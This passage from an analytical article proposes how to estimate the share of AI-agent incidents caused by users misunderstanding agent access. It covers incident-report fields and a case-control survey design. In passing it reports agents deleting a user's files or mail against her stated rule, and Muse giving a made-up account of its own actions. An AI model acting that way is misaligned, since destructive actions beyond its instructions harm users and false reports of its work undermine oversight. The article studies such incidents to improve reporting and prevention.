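It also would not mean that a better settings page could prevent 30% of incidents, because not everyone would read or believe it. In the example, if the page corrected the beliefs behind 40% of the 3,000 sessions and those users then behaved like people who had understood all along, it would prevent 12 of the 100 incidents. The number would be lower still if some of them learned about the access but changed nothing.

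### What incident reports should record

Better reports would make p easier to estimate. Later accounts of an incident can differ on basic facts. The OECD summary of Yue's case, which is labeled "AI generated", describes the agent as ignoring her rule, but Yue thought the program had lost it. Axios later wrote that the agent had deleted files from her Mac. Someone coding the incident from either account could record the wrong cause or the wrong kind of access.

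A dispute about Muse shows why an incident report should include the settings at the time. In September 2026 the journalist Jason Aten claimed that Muse had read private messages without permission, and Meta denied it. Reece (2026), in *Muse privacy and trust*, describes trying to reproduce this on another Mac with test code in Micro.blog, an app that, like Muse, runs without a sandbox. The operating system blocked access to the messages unless the user had granted the app Full Disk Access. Trying to go through another program triggered a further permission dialog. Reece concluded that Muse probably couldn't have read the messages without permission, but that it was very hard to work out afterwards what had gone wrong. Muse's own explanation didn't help, because its story about reading notifications was made up.

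Wang and colleagues found that neither repository records how autonomous the agent was, how many actions it took after the last human input, whether there was a checkpoint, whether anyone could undo the result or who suffered the harm. To show whether a misunderstanding of access was involved, a report would also need:

- the agent's version, permission mode, standing rules, connected accounts and sandbox settings, saved before anyone changes them
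- the tool calls that did the harm, any prompts the user saw and how the user answered them, taken from logs and not from the agent's account
- any limits the user had set, whether they were in the settings or the chat, and whether the model still had the instruction
- what the user thought the agent could do before the incident, in their own words, and when someone asked them
- whether the user thought the agent couldn't take the harmful action or only that it wouldn't
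- whether the user had wanted the agent to have that access.

The last two items would separate cases that otherwise look alike. If Yue had answered that the agent could delete mail but wouldn't, a coder could have counted her case as misplaced trust. If Robb had known that Muse could share his address and accepted the risk, the incident wouldn't be evidence of an access gap.

### Why incident-free sessions are needed

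To estimate RR, researchers also need to know what users believe about an agent's access when nothing goes wrong. Because incidents are rare, a case-control study would probably be the cheapest design. For each incident, researchers would select a few incident-free sessions with the same product, from about the same time and involving a similar task. They would then check users' answers against tests of each installation and compare the share of users in each group who had misunderstood the agent's access.

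Suppose they studied 100 incidents and 400 incident-free sessions drawn from the invented example above. They would expect to find a misunderstanding in 60 of the incidents and about 170 of the other sessions. The odds of a misunderstanding would be 60 to 40 in the first group and 170 to 230 in the second, giving an odds ratio of 2.03. This is close to the true RR of 2, as expected when incidents are rare. But the 95% interval would run from about 1.3 to 3.2, so even with p fixed at 0.6, the attributable fraction could be anywhere from 14% to 41%.

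Asking people about their beliefs only after an incident would also bias the comparison. Someone who has just lost a folder knows that the agent could delete it and may want to explain why they hadn't expected this, while someone whose session went well has no reason to reconsider. An agent's maker could avoid this by asking a random sample of users one question at the start of a session, such as whether the agent could delete a file outside the project folder without asking. Users could answer "yes", "it could, but it wouldn't", "no" or "I don't know". The maker would save each answer with the agent's settings and later check which sessions went wrong.

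Asking the question might prompt some people to check their settings. To measure this effect, the maker could compare the incident rate of users who were asked with that of similar users who weren't. The maker would also need to find harm that users hadn't noticed, such as by checking a random sample of logs. Otherwise, the study would miss these incidents, as public reports do.

A randomised trial of a better disclosure would measure how many incidents the disclosure prevented without requiring an estimate of p or RR, though it would need thousands of users if incidents were as rare as in the earlier calculation. If the disclosure clearly improved people's answers about access but incidents didn't fall, that would be some evidence that misunderstanding wasn't the main problem, at least for those users and that agent.
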